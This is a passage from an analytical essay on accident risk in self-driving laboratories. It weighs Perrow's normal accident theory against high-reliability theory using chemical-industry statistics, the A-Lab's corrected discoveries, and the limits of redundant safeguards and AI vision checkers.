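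Wolf's doctoral dissertation of 2000 measured complexity and coupling at 36 American refineries between 1992 and 1997. *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (Sammarco, 2003) describes the method. Wolf divided each refinery into processes and identified the points where operators monitored and controlled variables such as flow, pressure and temperature. He then estimated complexity as the greatest number of different states the whole refinery could be in. He rated refineries with continuous processes as tightly coupled and those with batch or semi-continuous processes as more loosely coupled. The complex, tightly coupled refineries had more accidental releases of hazardous materials and more fires and explosions.

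This result agrees with Perrow's theory, but the complexity index is hard to separate from size. Suppose a refinery has two processes with three control points each, and every point monitors flow, pressure and temperature, each of which can be low, normal or high. The index is then 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, and one more control point multiplies it by 27. Large refineries will therefore usually have a higher index than small ones. They also have more pipes that can leak, so they might have more accidents even if no two failures ever interacted.

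Wolf also counted all leaks and fires together, though most are probably component failures. Such a count doesn't confirm the theory, just as the death rate in mining doesn't refute it. To test the theory, Wolf would have had to count separately the accidents in which several failures interacted unexpectedly.

A later study, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), covered 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship between a refinery's resources and its number of accidental releases (p = 0.01). Chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong in about one in a hundred such studies. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. Wolf treated resources as part of coupling, because managers who cut budgets also cut slack. This fits what happened to the captain of the Torrey Canyon, but high-reliability researchers would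 predict the same relationship, since a refinery that is short of money is likely to train fewer people and postpone repairs. The finding therefore gives managers good reason to protect the maintenance budget, but it is weak evidence for one theory over the other.

### What the chemical industry's accident records show

Much larger samples come from a US law that requires facilities with more than a threshold amount of certain toxic or flammable chemicals to report their accidents. Kleindorfer, Lowe and colleagues (2007), in *Accident Epidemiology and the RMP Rule*, analysed reports that 15,145 facilities filed in 1999 and 2000, each covering the previous five years. The facilities reported 1,896 accidents, but only 1,173 of them (7.7%) had any, and 338 had more than one.

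If those accidents had been spread across the facilities at random, only about 110 facilities would have had more than one. The actual number was three times that, so some facilities were persistently more dangerous than others. Perrow would expect this, but differences in the facilities' size, materials or management could also explain it.

*The Role of Hazardousness and Regulatory Practice in the Accidental Release* (Elliott, Kleindorfer and Lowe, 2003) reports that the chance of an accident over five years rose from less than 3% at facilities with fewer than ten employees to nearly 30% at those with 1,000, and then levelled off. The paper also scores each facility's hazard by the number of listed chemicals on site and how far the stock of each exceeds its threshold. One chemical at 32 times its threshold scores 5, and so do five chemicals at twice theirs. The chance of an accident was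 less than 4% for facilities that scored below 5 and about 40% for those that scored between 50 and 150.

Neither a facility's size nor its hazard score measures complexity in Perrow's sense. A warehouse could store a huge amount of chlorine in a simple, linear arrangement and still get a high hazard score. But complex plants tend to have more staff and more chemicals, so unless a study controls for both, their effects may look like effects of complexity. Facilities covered by the federal rules on process safety had far more accidents than others, and size and hazard scores explained only about half of the difference. Regulators aim such rules at dangerous processes, so the remaining difference is not good evidence that the rules cause accidents.

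For laboratories, these figures suggest that a small stock of chemicals may protect people more than a low position on Perrow's chart. They can't show how much, because many laboratories hold too little of the listed chemicals to appear in the data.

### What a comparable study of laboratories would need

A study of self-driving laboratories would need to record how much each one runs, since one that runs 100 experiments a day has more opportunities for accidents than one that runs ten. Incidents per 1,000 experiments and per 1,000 unattended hours would both be useful. The laboratories would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Even under the US chemical rules, 23% of the accidents in the first set of reports involved no injury, damage or evacuation, and facilities interpreted some of the questions differently.

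Complexity would need a measure that does not simply grow with the number of machines. Researchers could give staff a simulated fault and record how often staff correctly predict which other parts it will affect. This is closer to Perrow's idea than a count of arrows, and it would improve on Sammarco's questionnaire by testing what people know. Researchers could measure coupling directly as the time left after a fault minus the time needed to respond. They should measure it for the most hazardous step in each campaign as well as for the average step, because a single dangerous reaction would barely show in an average over a month of harmless powders.

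Someone would then have to classify each incident as a component failure or a system accident without knowing how the laboratory had scored. Otherwise an investigator who knew that a laboratory was complex might look harder for interactions. The analysis would also have to compare laboratories with similar chemicals, energy and staffing.

The greatest obstacle is the number of laboratories needed. Suppose that the chance of a reportable incident each year is 4% in loosely coupled laboratories and 8% in tightly coupled ones. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 550 years of operation in each group, or 55 laboratories per group observed for ten years. Such a study would compare rates across many laboratories, so it would avoid Silvast and Kelman's objection that a safe record never disproves the theory. But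 most of the equipment would be obsolete before the study ended.

Researchers could get results sooner by counting minor incidents, such as dropped vials and jammed racks, which are much more common than serious accidents. This works only if both have the same causes. In a study of American chemical facilities, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2007) found only weak evidence that good everyday safety prevents major accidents. A laboratory that rarely drops a vial may still be badly prepared for a runaway reaction, so researchers would need to count near misses with hazardous reactions separately.

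## What has gone wrong so far, and how bad it could get

Perrow and the high-reliability researchers would expect different accident records. If Perrow is right, serious accidents in complex, tightly coupled laboratories will be rare and baffling, and investigators will find several small faults but no serious mistake. If the high-reliability researchers are right, investigators will usually find warnings that people noticed but did not follow up, and similar laboratories will have very different records depending on how actively their staff look for problems.

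Both theories predict many minor faults, so a jammed rack isn't evidence for either. Deciding which theory fits better requires a detailed account of which faults occurred, whether they interacted and who knew about them beforehand. The builders of self-driving laboratories seem to have published few such accounts.

### When the machines stop

The A-Lab halts overnight when an ingredient runs out, a rack jams or a sample spills. Its staff once attached a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could start it (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*).

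Jams, spills and shortages are component failures by Perrow's definition. Each follows a foreseeable path, and the laboratory stops before anything worse happens. A spill could still combine with other faults to cause a more serious accident. Sisson does not say what spilled, how often the laboratory halts or what else was wrong at the time, so we cannot tell from the article whether interacting faults caused any of the halts.

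AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also needed human help. Its AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments, and its builders described it in *Nature* in November 2026. In one demonstration, it stored digital information in DNA and read it back correctly. The full cycle took 11,382 hardware operations, according to 江 (2026), in *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世*, a Chinese newspaper article. People had to help with a few equipment failures, according to Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*. They also prepared the reagents, restocked supplies and interpreted some of the results.

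Occasional breakdowns are unsurprising in a sequence that long. If each operation had one chance in 10,000 of failing, the chance that all 11,382 would succeed would be 0.9999¹¹³⁸², or 32%. Even if each had only one chance in 100,000 of failing, about one cycle in nine would include a failure. Ordinary wear is enough to explain this, without any unexpected interaction. The failures were therefore probably component failures, but neither account identifies the machines involved or explains what went wrong.

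Reports on the University of Liverpool's mobile robot chemist, from 2020, are even less detailed. The robot moves around a laboratory and operates its equipment. Tobias and Wahab write that it performed 688 experiments in eight days and found better catalysts for producing hydrogen from water. They list no stoppages, but a short summary of a robot's discoveries would be unlikely to mention minor failures such as a dropped vial.

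These accounts can't be used to test the prediction that similar laboratories will have very different records. One mentions halts without giving a number, one reports "a few" and one doesn't mention them. Even if all three gave exact numbers, a laboratory that reported more halts than another might only have logged them more thoroughly.

### Failed experiments and false results

A failed experiment is a normal part of research. In its first reported campaign, the A-Lab tried 353 recipes over 17 days, and only 30% of them produced the intended compound. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) explains why the lab never made 17 of its 57 targets. Slow reactions hindered 11 of them. Staff later made two of these by regrinding the powders by hand and heating them to higher temperatures, steps that were not available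 to the planner. Three other targets probably failed because of errors in the calculations that had predicted they would be stable.

One failure is more relevant to safety. The recipes for a calcium chromium phosphate used ingredients that decompose when heated and evaporate above 450 °C, so part of the mixture left the crucible before it could react. This spoiled the product but apparently caused no other harm. The planner did not model this evaporation, however, and with a more toxic ingredient the same omission could have released a dangerous gas from the furnace.

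A false result is more serious than a failed experiment because other people may rely on it. The original version of the A-Lab paper reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. In a critique described by Chemistry World (2024), Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and their colleagues concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. In many crystals, different elements occupy the same kind of position at random, which chemists call compositional disorder. The A-Lab's predictions were based on perfectly ordered crystals. According to Palgrave, two-thirds of the predicted compounds were ordered versions of materials that chemists already knew in disordered form. He also compared the software's analysis of the X-ray scans to the work of a complete novice.

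Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied that a person could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The team later re-examined the scans by hand and corrected the paper, which now reports 36 successes and four inconclusive cases among 57 targets. It also specifies that the targets were absent from the data used to train the laboratory's recipe software, so they were new to the laboratory but not necessarily to science.

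This episode looks a little like a system accident, because one weakness hid another. The same database of ordered structures supplied both the targets and the simulated X-ray patterns that the software used to check the products. A known, disordered material could therefore pass for a new, ordered one, and the automatic check that followed was unlikely to catch the mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason.

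By Perrow's standard, though, the mistake was avoidable, since disorder is common in such materials and Palgrave raised the problem soon after the paper appeared. High-reliability theory explains it somewhat better, because a specialist checking the results before publication would probably have noticed the problem. It isn't a clear case of a neglected warning, because the published criticism came after the paper and the team did respond, although the correction took about two years.

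By then the original result had spread. A 2026 review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds from 58 attempts. This error is unlikely to harm anyone, because the team chose targets that should be stable in air. But a laboratory that misidentified an explosive compound and published the recipe could endanger people elsewhere who followed it.

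### Limits missing from the planner's model

The most general account of failures comes from *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of laboratories that work with materials such as gels and polymers. The review concludes that the loop more often becomes unreliable because of physical conditions that its model leaves out than because of a slightly inferior optimizer, which is seldom the main problem.

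In their judgement, the most frequent failures are broken constraints and poor models of what the equipment can do. The planner may propose a mixture that separates into layers, sets before the robot can dispense it, or clogs the dispenser. It may also choose a setting outside an instrument's working range. An overconfident model can keep proposing experiments like these after they have failed. The real limits also shift as instruments drift and reagents age.

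Perrow would call a clogged dispenser a component failure, because anyone who has handled gels could foresee it. Leveson would call it a failure of control, because the planner lacks a limit it needs, even though the pump, the robot and the optimizer may all work as specified. Her account explains these everyday failures better than the other two theories, because such failures can happen without an unusual combination of faults or careless staff.

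Chen and colleagues give no counts, however, and most of their examples are wasted experiments. The most common failures may not be the ones that hurt people. Their remark that drift makes the other problems worse is closer to Perrow's idea, since it involves two faults that interact. But they describe this as a general pattern and don't trace it through a particular incident, so it isn't a documented system accident.

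### Failures in simulation

Real failures are expensive and dangerous to collect, so some researchers simulate them. *LabRobFail* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of more than 20,000 simulated robot runs, some normal and some faulty, across more than 70 laboratory tasks. It sorts the failures into 11 types. In one, the gripper closes beside a beaker instead of around it. In another, the arm makes stirring movements before it has picked up the glass rod.

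The program that generates the failures can disturb the robot's movements, alter physical properties such as friction and viscosity, or reorder the steps and substitute the wrong object. It can make all of these changes in the same run, so it could produce interacting faults. But the dataset lists only one type and one start time for each failure, and none of the examples shows two faults combining. A model trained on the data correctly identified whether a run had failed in 91% of familiar test cases. That result is little evidence of how the model would handle one fault that conceals another.

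Researchers could adapt the simulator to test Perrow's idea. The 11 fault types can form 55 pairs and 165 sets of three. They could run each combination at many strengths and look for cases in which every fault is harmless alone but the combination breaks something. They would learn how common such combinations are in a simulated laboratory, but not in a real one, which has worn parts and vapours that the simulator leaves out.

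LabRobFail is also a poor guide to how badly people might be hurt. Its "safety" category covers hazardous mixtures, but the two examples are a glass rod that enters a beaker at the wrong angle and a flask that the robot does not put back. The model rates severity on a scale whose "fatal" level means damaged equipment.

### Injuries, fires and releases

Szymanski and colleagues describe the A-Lab's results and failed syntheses without mentioning an injury or a fire. Turner mentions neither in his account of AutoDNA. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* calls for safeguards against "potential accidents", from near misses to catastrophic failures, but that is not evidence that any have happened.

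These accounts do not show whether a self-driving laboratory has ever injured someone, caught fire or released a dangerous substance. Researchers writing about new materials have little reason to report a burnt hand, and a company may prefer not to publicize a small fire.

Injuries can also be missing from an organization's records when the injured person works for someone else. Perrow describes how American petrochemical companies increasingly gave their most dangerous maintenance work to outside contractors. When contractors' employees died, the deaths did not appear in the industry's own safety statistics. Similarly, if a robot arm crushed the hand of a technician sent by the manufacturer to clear a jam, the injury might appear only in the manufacturer's records. A researcher who ordered the experiment through a cloud laboratory might never hear about it.

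### What a clean record would prove

Suppose that none of the A-Lab's 353 experiments caused an accident. Common sense suggests that its accident rate must be low, and statistics can show how low. If each experiment independently has a chance p of causing an accident, the chance of getting through n experiments without one is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest plausible accident rate, p, after n experiments without an accident is the rate at which the chance of such a record is 5%. When n is large, this rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 353 experiments, 3/n is 0.85%, or about one accident in every 118 experiments. At any higher rate, fewer than 5% of such campaigns would finish without an accident, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than this.

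That is weak assurance for a laboratory that runs about 21 experiments a day, because it would have an accident roughly every six days at the highest plausible rate.

The same calculation works for other campaigns. OpenAI and Ginkgo ran more than 36,000 reactions in two months, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. The table's figures are valid only if none of the three campaigns had an accident, which their published descriptions do not establish.

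| Campaign | Experiments | Days | Highest plausible rate per experiment | Highest plausible rate over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | 353 | 17 | 1 in 118 | One accident every 6 days |
| Liverpool robot | 688 | 8 | 1 in 229 | One accident every 3 days |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | 36,000 | About 60 | 1 in 12,000 | One accident every 20 days |

The last campaign included about 100 times as many experiments as the A-Lab's but lasted less than four times as long. Which column matters depends on what causes accidents. If the danger lies in individual reactions, each reaction is a separate test of safety. If it comes from worn parts or a scheduler error, thousands of reactions on the same day may count as little more than one test. Experiments that share a furnace or a plate are not independent either, so the rates in the "per experiment" column may understate the risk.

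Perrow's kind of accident could easily be too rare to appear in records this short. He cites the sociologist Scott Snook's study of how a combination of many small mistakes led two American fighter planes to shoot down two helicopters full of peacekeeping officials in clear weather. One of the operation's more than 1,000 sorties went wrong. If a laboratory had one accident per 1,000 experiments, a campaign of 353 experiments would have a 70% chance of finishing without an accident, and a campaign of 688 would have a 50% chance.

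Much lower accident rates take far longer to establish. To show with 95% confidence that a type of laboratory has fewer than one system accident per 1,000 years of operation, researchers would need about 3,000 years of operation without one, which a hundred laboratories would take 30 years to accumulate.

The calculation also assumes that future experiments will be as risky as past ones. This is a bigger problem for self-driving laboratories than for most machinery, because the planner's job is to choose different experiments. Three hundred safe reactions at 60 °C are little evidence that the first at 120 °C will be safe. A clean record is better evidence about the robots than about the chemistry, because the robots repeat the same movements.

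### Small quantities and living organisms

The amount of material limits the harm that most chemical accidents can do. The A-Lab makes samples of several grams. If a vial released one gram of a toxic gas and the gas spread evenly through a room of 100 cubic metres, its concentration would be 10 milligrams per cubic metre. Depending on the gas, that could injure everyone in the room, and anyone near the vial would breathe in much more. If the same gram spread over a square kilometre to a height of 10 metres, it would be 100,000 times more dilute and unlikely to harm anybody.

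This reassurance has exceptions. A fire that starts in one vial may spread to a cupboard full of solvent, so the amount that matters is everything the fire can reach. A few poisons can kill in milligram doses. For most chemistry, however, the worst plausible accident would harm people in the room or the building, but not in the surrounding town.

Living organisms are different because they can multiply. One bacterium that divides every 30 minutes will have about a million descendants after ten hours if it has enough food and space. Disease can also multiply as it passes between people, depending on R, the average number of people each infected person infects. If R stays at 2, one infected technician will lead to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of transmission. If R stays at 0.5, the outbreak will average two cases in total, including the technician (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... = 2). The amount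 that escapes affects whether the technician becomes ill, but after that the size of the outbreak depends on R.

A biological laboratory is therefore not necessarily more dangerous than a chemical one. Adam, an early robot scientist that Tobias and Wahab describe, studied genes in yeast, which would probably do little harm if it escaped. AutoDNA's demonstrations used only nucleic acids, and DNA in a tube does not multiply unless something copies it. The risk would be greater if the same machines handled a virus that spreads between people.

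AutoDNA simulates the code for its instruments before running it. Turner notes that this might catch a mistake such as trying to measure a sample that isn't in the instrument yet. It would not catch a correct procedure for making something dangerous. He quotes a commentary by James Zou that distinguishes operational safety from biosecurity for this reason. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's builders, agrees that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with steps that a person must authorize. Perrow's theory and high-reliability theory are both about accidents, so they don't cover deliberate misuse. But it would be an accident if a user or an AI agent ordered a dangerous procedure without recognizing the danger.

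### Why there has been only one Bhopal

The 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people, according to Perrow. In *Accidents, Normal*, he argues that such a disaster has happened only once, although hundreds of chemical plants with the same potential have existed for decades, because a catastrophe needs many conditions at once. The plant must hold a large volume of toxic or explosive material, and the wind must blow the right way or a spark must be present. People must live nearby in houses that let the gas in, with no warning and no knowledge of what it is. The plant's emergency response must also be inadequate. If any of these conditions is missing, the accident may be much smaller.

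Some accidents did less harm than they could have, largely because of when they happened. A vapour cloud that could have destroyed a Florida suburb formed at night, when there were no cars around to ignite it. The 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England devastated the site and part of the nearby town, but it happened on a Saturday, when few workers were at the plant and most of the townspeople were away shopping.

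After Bhopal, another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, had a similar leak, but it released less gas, the chemical was somewhat less toxic, and few people were outdoors. About 100 people were treated in hospital. Government inspectors had declared the plant very safe shortly before the leak, but when they returned afterwards they called it an accident waiting to happen.

Perrow counts 17 American releases that had Bhopal's potential, none of which had Bhopal's result. Using the calculation for clean records, the highest plausible chance that such a release will become catastrophic is still about 16%, or roughly one in six. (The shortcut 3/n gives 18%, because it is less accurate for small numbers.) Twenty years without a catastrophe therefore could not show that the next release would be harmless. Perrow suspects that those in power keep building risky systems partly because it is hard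 to kill hundreds of people at once.

A self-driving laboratory that works with grams of material usually lacks the first condition, and the wind and the neighbours hardly matter. An infectious organism would need fewer of the conditions, because it does not have to escape in large amounts and an infected person can carry it out of the building regardless of the wind. There may also be no warning, because people can pass on some infections before they feel ill.

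### Abandon, scale back or redesign

Perrow advised society to abandon some systems, scale others back sharply, or redesign them to be more linear and more loosely coupled. He meant this for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land and the living things on it. His advice therefore depends on how much harm a system can do, as well as on its position on the chart. AlphaFlow scored as both complex and fairly tightly coupled, but its very narrow channels hold little liquid, so an accident there might be inevitable in Perrow's sense without being a reason to shut it down.

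Scaling back makes sense for chemistry because half as much of a mixture can release only half as much energy or gas. But the A-Lab makes several grams at a time so that researchers can test the powders in devices, which smaller samples might not allow. A laboratory could screen recipes with much smaller samples and make larger ones only of materials that had already proved safe to handle.

Smaller samples offer much less protection against an organism that multiplies, so scaling back would instead mean choosing a strain that cannot survive outside the laboratory or infect people. Redesign could mean keeping living material away from shared robots and sterilizing all waste with heat, whether or not the software has recorded it as contaminated.

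For a virus that spreads easily between people, "abandon" could mean giving up either the automation or the experiment. If a laboratory gives up only the automation, people will have to handle the virus by hand, which may expose them more often. A sealed, automated cabinet might be safer until a rack jams and someone has to open it. Perrow's reasoning applies more naturally to the experiment, which creates the potential for catastrophe.

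A high-reliability researcher might be right that careful staff can contain even a dangerous virus, but would struggle to prove it from a record of success. If an escape would kill 1,000 people, and society would accept an average of one death per 1,000 years of laboratory operation, the chance of an escape would have to be below one in a million per year. Demonstrating that would take about three million years without an escape. A laboratory could make a better case by showing that the organism cannot spread, because that argument would still hold if the staff made a mistake.

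The people who decide whether to take such a risk may also suffer little of the harm. Perrow calls this the socialization of risk. In his example, a large reinsurance company found that it earned more by moving premiums between currencies than by insuring property carefully. It cut the number of property inspectors and encouraged the rest to accept riskier buildings. More of the buildings burned or exploded, but the company's trading profits more than covered its losses, while the public suffered the extra fires. When a vial bursts, the laboratory loses equipment and its own staff may be hurt, so it has good reason to prevent another accident. Most of the harm from an escaped virus would fall on strangers, which is a reason for someone outside the laboratory to decide which organisms its robots may handle.

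## Whether more safeguards and checkers make these laboratories safer

Managers who worry about accidents usually add safeguards, such as a second balance, a camera or an AI program that reviews the planner's choices. Engineers call a safeguard redundancy if it does or checks a job that another part, person or program already does. High-reliability researchers count redundancy among the causes of safety. According to Dulac and colleagues, Karlene Roberts distinguished duplicated parts, such as backup computers, from duplicated people, such as several sailors doing the same check.

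Perrow and Sagan reply that a safeguard can itself cause an accident. *Accidents, Normal* points out that one of the four failures at Three Mile Island was in a newly installed safety device.

### The Fermi reactor

Liquid sodium cooled the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1959 its builders attached pieces of zirconium to a cone that guided the sodium into the core. The zirconium was meant to limit the damage if the reactor lost all its coolant flow. One piece later broke off and blocked the flow of sodium.

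In June and August 1966, workers noticed that the sodium leaving some fuel bundles was much too hot, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*. Staff suspected a blockage, so they moved some bundles and raised the power to investigate. On 5 October, with the reactor at about 30% of full power, radiation alarms went off and staff shut it down. Touran (2022) reports that the zirconium had blocked 97% of the flow to two bundles, which partly melted.

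Dulac and colleagues write that the accident permanently disabled the reactor, but workers restarted it several years later. The zirconium safeguard had created a real hazard, and workers did not replace it because engineers had since concluded that the event it guarded against, a complete loss of coolant flow, was impossible.

Only one part broke, so the accident does not fit Perrow's definition of a system accident very well, though it supports his warning about safeguards. High-reliability researchers could point to the early warnings, but the fuel melted while the staff were investigating them. The accident also shows that even a very simple safeguard can interact with the rest of a system, since the zirconium had no software, sensors or moving parts.

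### Sagan's three mechanisms

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans wanted more guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure. His three reasons also apply to other safeguards.

An extra part brings its own ways to fail, and some of them can make the whole system fail. Ghaffarzadegan explains this in *How a System Backfires* with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. Suppose that a plane can fly on any one engine, and that on each flight an engine has one chance in 1,000 of stopping and one in 100,000 of starting a fire that destroys the plane. With one engine, the chance of losing the plane is about 1 in 990. A second engine cuts it to about 1 in 48,000. A third raises it to about 1 in 33,000, because it adds another engine that can catch fire, and the chance of both engines stopping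 was already very small. Similarly, a backup hydrogen cylinder keeps an experiment going when the first runs out, but it gives the laboratory twice as many cylinders that can leak.

Backups are also vulnerable to common-cause failures, like the one behind the A-Lab's mistaken discoveries. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) mentions a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines all ran through the part of the fuselage that an accident destroyed. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the rubber seals off all three oil plugs. Norman also describes a pilot who decided that his three engines could not all be failing, since the chance was one in a million. Such a figure usually assumes that the engines fail independently.

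Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which each checker takes less care because others are checking too. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have had a better chance of finding the mistake. The crash can't establish this, since the reviewers may all have missed the mistake for another reason, such as relying on the same drawing.

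The third mechanism is overcompensation, which means taking more risk because a safeguard exists. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather partly because managers expected a backup seal to hold if the main one failed. Instead, the main seal's failure led the backup to fail too. In a laboratory, staff who trust an automatic cut-off may leave a more dangerous reaction running overnight.

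A fourth problem, Norman adds, is that conscientious people will defeat a safeguard that stops them from working. They prop open locked doors and write down complicated passwords. A chemist who gets a hazard alert on their phone every few minutes will probably mute the alerts.

Some critics, including Yellman (2006) in *Redundancy in Designs*, think Sagan exaggerated. Yellman divides related failures into two types. In the first, one failure causes the next, as with Challenger's seals, and engineers can sometimes prevent this by separating the parts. In the second, an outside cause affects both parts, as with the missing seals on the L-1011, and having different people maintain each part may help. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepts that managers should think carefully about the number of guards, but notes that Sagan's arguments do not rule out a substantial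 benefit from adding more.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated a guard force to test the three mechanisms. As managers hired more guards, security rose at first and then fell, because some of the recruits were infiltrators. Shirking made this worse. Overcompensation did not reduce security by itself but left the system more vulnerable to infiltrators. The result depends on the assumption that managers' capacity to supervise stays fixed as the number of guards grows. The same thing can happen in a laboratory that buys eight more sensors but still has one technician to calibrate them.

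### What a shared cause does to the odds

Suppose a checker misses one fault in 100. If two such checkers work independently, together they will miss one fault in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each checker's misses have a cause that affects both, such as poor lighting. If p is the chance that one checker misses a fault and β is the fraction of misses with a shared cause, the chance that both miss it is approximately:

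βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, and the second is 0.009² = 0.000081. Their sum is 0.001081, or about 1 in 925. The table extends the calculation to a third checker with the same weakness.

| Checkers | All miss the fault, if independent | All miss the fault, if a tenth of misses share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |

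The second checker is still well worth having because it reduces missed faults by a factor of nine, but the third achieves almost nothing. Improving the lighting so that only a twentieth of misses share a cause would reduce the chance that both checkers miss a fault to about 1 in 1,700, which is much better than adding a third checker.

On the same figures, Sagan's other mechanisms would have to be strong to cancel the benefit of a second checker. If a tenth of misses are shared, two checkers do worse than one careful checker only if shirking makes each of them miss more than about 6.5 faults in 100. Overcompensation would cancel the benefit if staff, trusting the second check, ran more than about nine times as many hazardous experiments. These are large changes, so redundancy should usually reduce missed faults. The calculation leaves out any new hazard the checker itself creates, which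 was the problem with the zirconium in the Fermi reactor.

### Three safeguards for laboratories with mobile robots

Researchers at the University of Liverpool have led work on three safeguards for laboratories in which mobile robots carry samples between instruments.

*PREVENT* equips a robot with two cameras and two gas sensors. While the robot drives, an image classifier checks the floor ahead for anything unusual and a sensor measures solvent vapour, and either can stop the robot. A second AI model then identifies the hazard and either lets the robot continue or alerts a chemist, who must give permission before the robot moves again. The robot makes similar checks before it picks up a rack or puts one down.

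In separate tests, the classifier was right 92% to 97% of the time, the second model 90% to 98% after training on pictures of the laboratory, and the gas sensors 88% to 90%. The complete system then had no misses or false alarms in 60 runs, half of which included a hazard. Without the system, the robot failed in every hazardous run. The checks made hazard-free tasks between 8% and 57% longer. Thirty hazards are too few to show that misses are rare, because by the earlier calculation for clean records, the system could still be missing nearly 10% of hazards.

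The second AI model runs only after an alarm, so it can reduce false alarms but can't catch a hazard that the earlier checks missed. It can also add misses by dismissing correct alarms. If the classifier misses 4% of hazards and the second model wrongly clears 5% of the hazards it examines, a system that relied on both would miss 8.8% of hazards, more than twice as many as the classifier alone.

*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues, 2025) describes a module that checks whether a robot has put a rack or plate down properly. LIRA uses a vision-language model, a type of AI that answers questions about images, to judge whether the rack is in place, which way it is off and whether the robot can correct it. If the robot can correct it, it nudges the rack and checks again. If the rack is twisted,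 the robot calls a person.

LIRA made five mistakes in 200 tests in which people misplaced racks and plates by hand. The paper does not report how many were missed errors and how many were false alarms. The robot also picked up or inserted objects 600 times over eight hours without a failure. This is good evidence of the robot's accuracy but little evidence of LIRA's ability to catch mistakes, since the robot made none during that run. LIRA also cut the arm's working time by 36%, mainly by replacing a slow method of finding positions by touch, so a safeguard does not always slow a laboratory down.

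*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors the whole room. A vision-language model checks for people who have collapsed or are not wearing lab coats, and infrared cameras check for overheating equipment. The system can play warnings, message staff, freeze the robots or move them away from danger. The team tested it with recordings from a real laboratory, because lighting fires or having people fake emergencies near working robots would have been unsafe.

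The more accurate of two models identified lab coats correctly in 97.5% of simple images, but in only 83% of images with up to three people, some partly hidden. In similarly crowded images, it detected 97% of simulated collapses but raised a false alarm for 17% of normal postures. If one image in 10,000 showed a real collapse, the model would raise about 1,700 false alarms for every real collapse.

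An older and much faster image model, YOLO, raised false alarms for only 2% of normal images but missed 37% of the collapses. Combining the two models reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If their errors were independent, an alarm that went off when either model detected a collapse would miss about 1% of collapses but go off for 19% of normal images. An alarm that required both models to agree would go off for only 0.4% of normal images but miss 39% of collapses. A laboratory therefore has to decide which error matters more before it adds a second checker.

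### Several faults at once

None of the three papers reports a systematic trial with several faults at once, although Perrow's theory is mainly about such combinations.

*PREVENT* came closest. In one scenario, the researchers hid a spill from the camera under a sheet of paper, and the combined system still stopped the robot. In another test, the second AI model made five mistakes in 51 images of a vial rack, mostly when an image contained both a spill and an obstruction, a combination missing from its training images. The researchers list each of the complete system's 30 hazardous runs as either an object or a spill.

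LIRA's tests varied the position of racks and plates. Chemist Eye ranks simultaneous hazards, with fire first, then medical emergencies, then missing lab coats, but the paper doesn't report testing this rule. None of the papers reports testing a hazard together with a faulty sensor, as happened in the invented accident when the balance drifted while the gripper wore out.

Such tests would be fairly easy to arrange. Researchers could smear a camera lens, set a gas sensor to read slightly low and leave an open vial of water or ethanol in the rack, first one at a time and then together. If the system catches each fault alone but misses the combination, they have found the kind of interaction between failures that Perrow described, without hurting anybody.

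### How independent are two AI checkers?

In the tests of *PREVENT*, the image classifier and the gas sensor both had trouble with uncapped vials in the farthest slots of the rack. Distance caused both problems, even though a camera measures light and a gas sensor measures vapour. A shorter rack, or a second look from the other side, might help more than another sensor in the same place.

Two AI models that examine the same picture can fail for the same reasons. Glare on the lens hides the same information from both. They may also have learned from similar images and so have the same gaps. All three Liverpool systems use the same type of depth camera, and LIRA and Chemist Eye both use vision-language models from the LLaVA family. A laboratory that installed all three would therefore have less protection than three independent systems would provide.

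However, the models do not always make the same mistakes. When *PREVENT*'s robot was driving, its classifier's errors mostly involved small transparent objects, while the second model mostly mistook patterns on the floor for objects. That suggests some independence, but none of the three papers reports how often two checkers missed the same fault. The one-tenth in the calculation above is therefore an assumption, and the true fraction for two AI models sharing one camera could be much higher.

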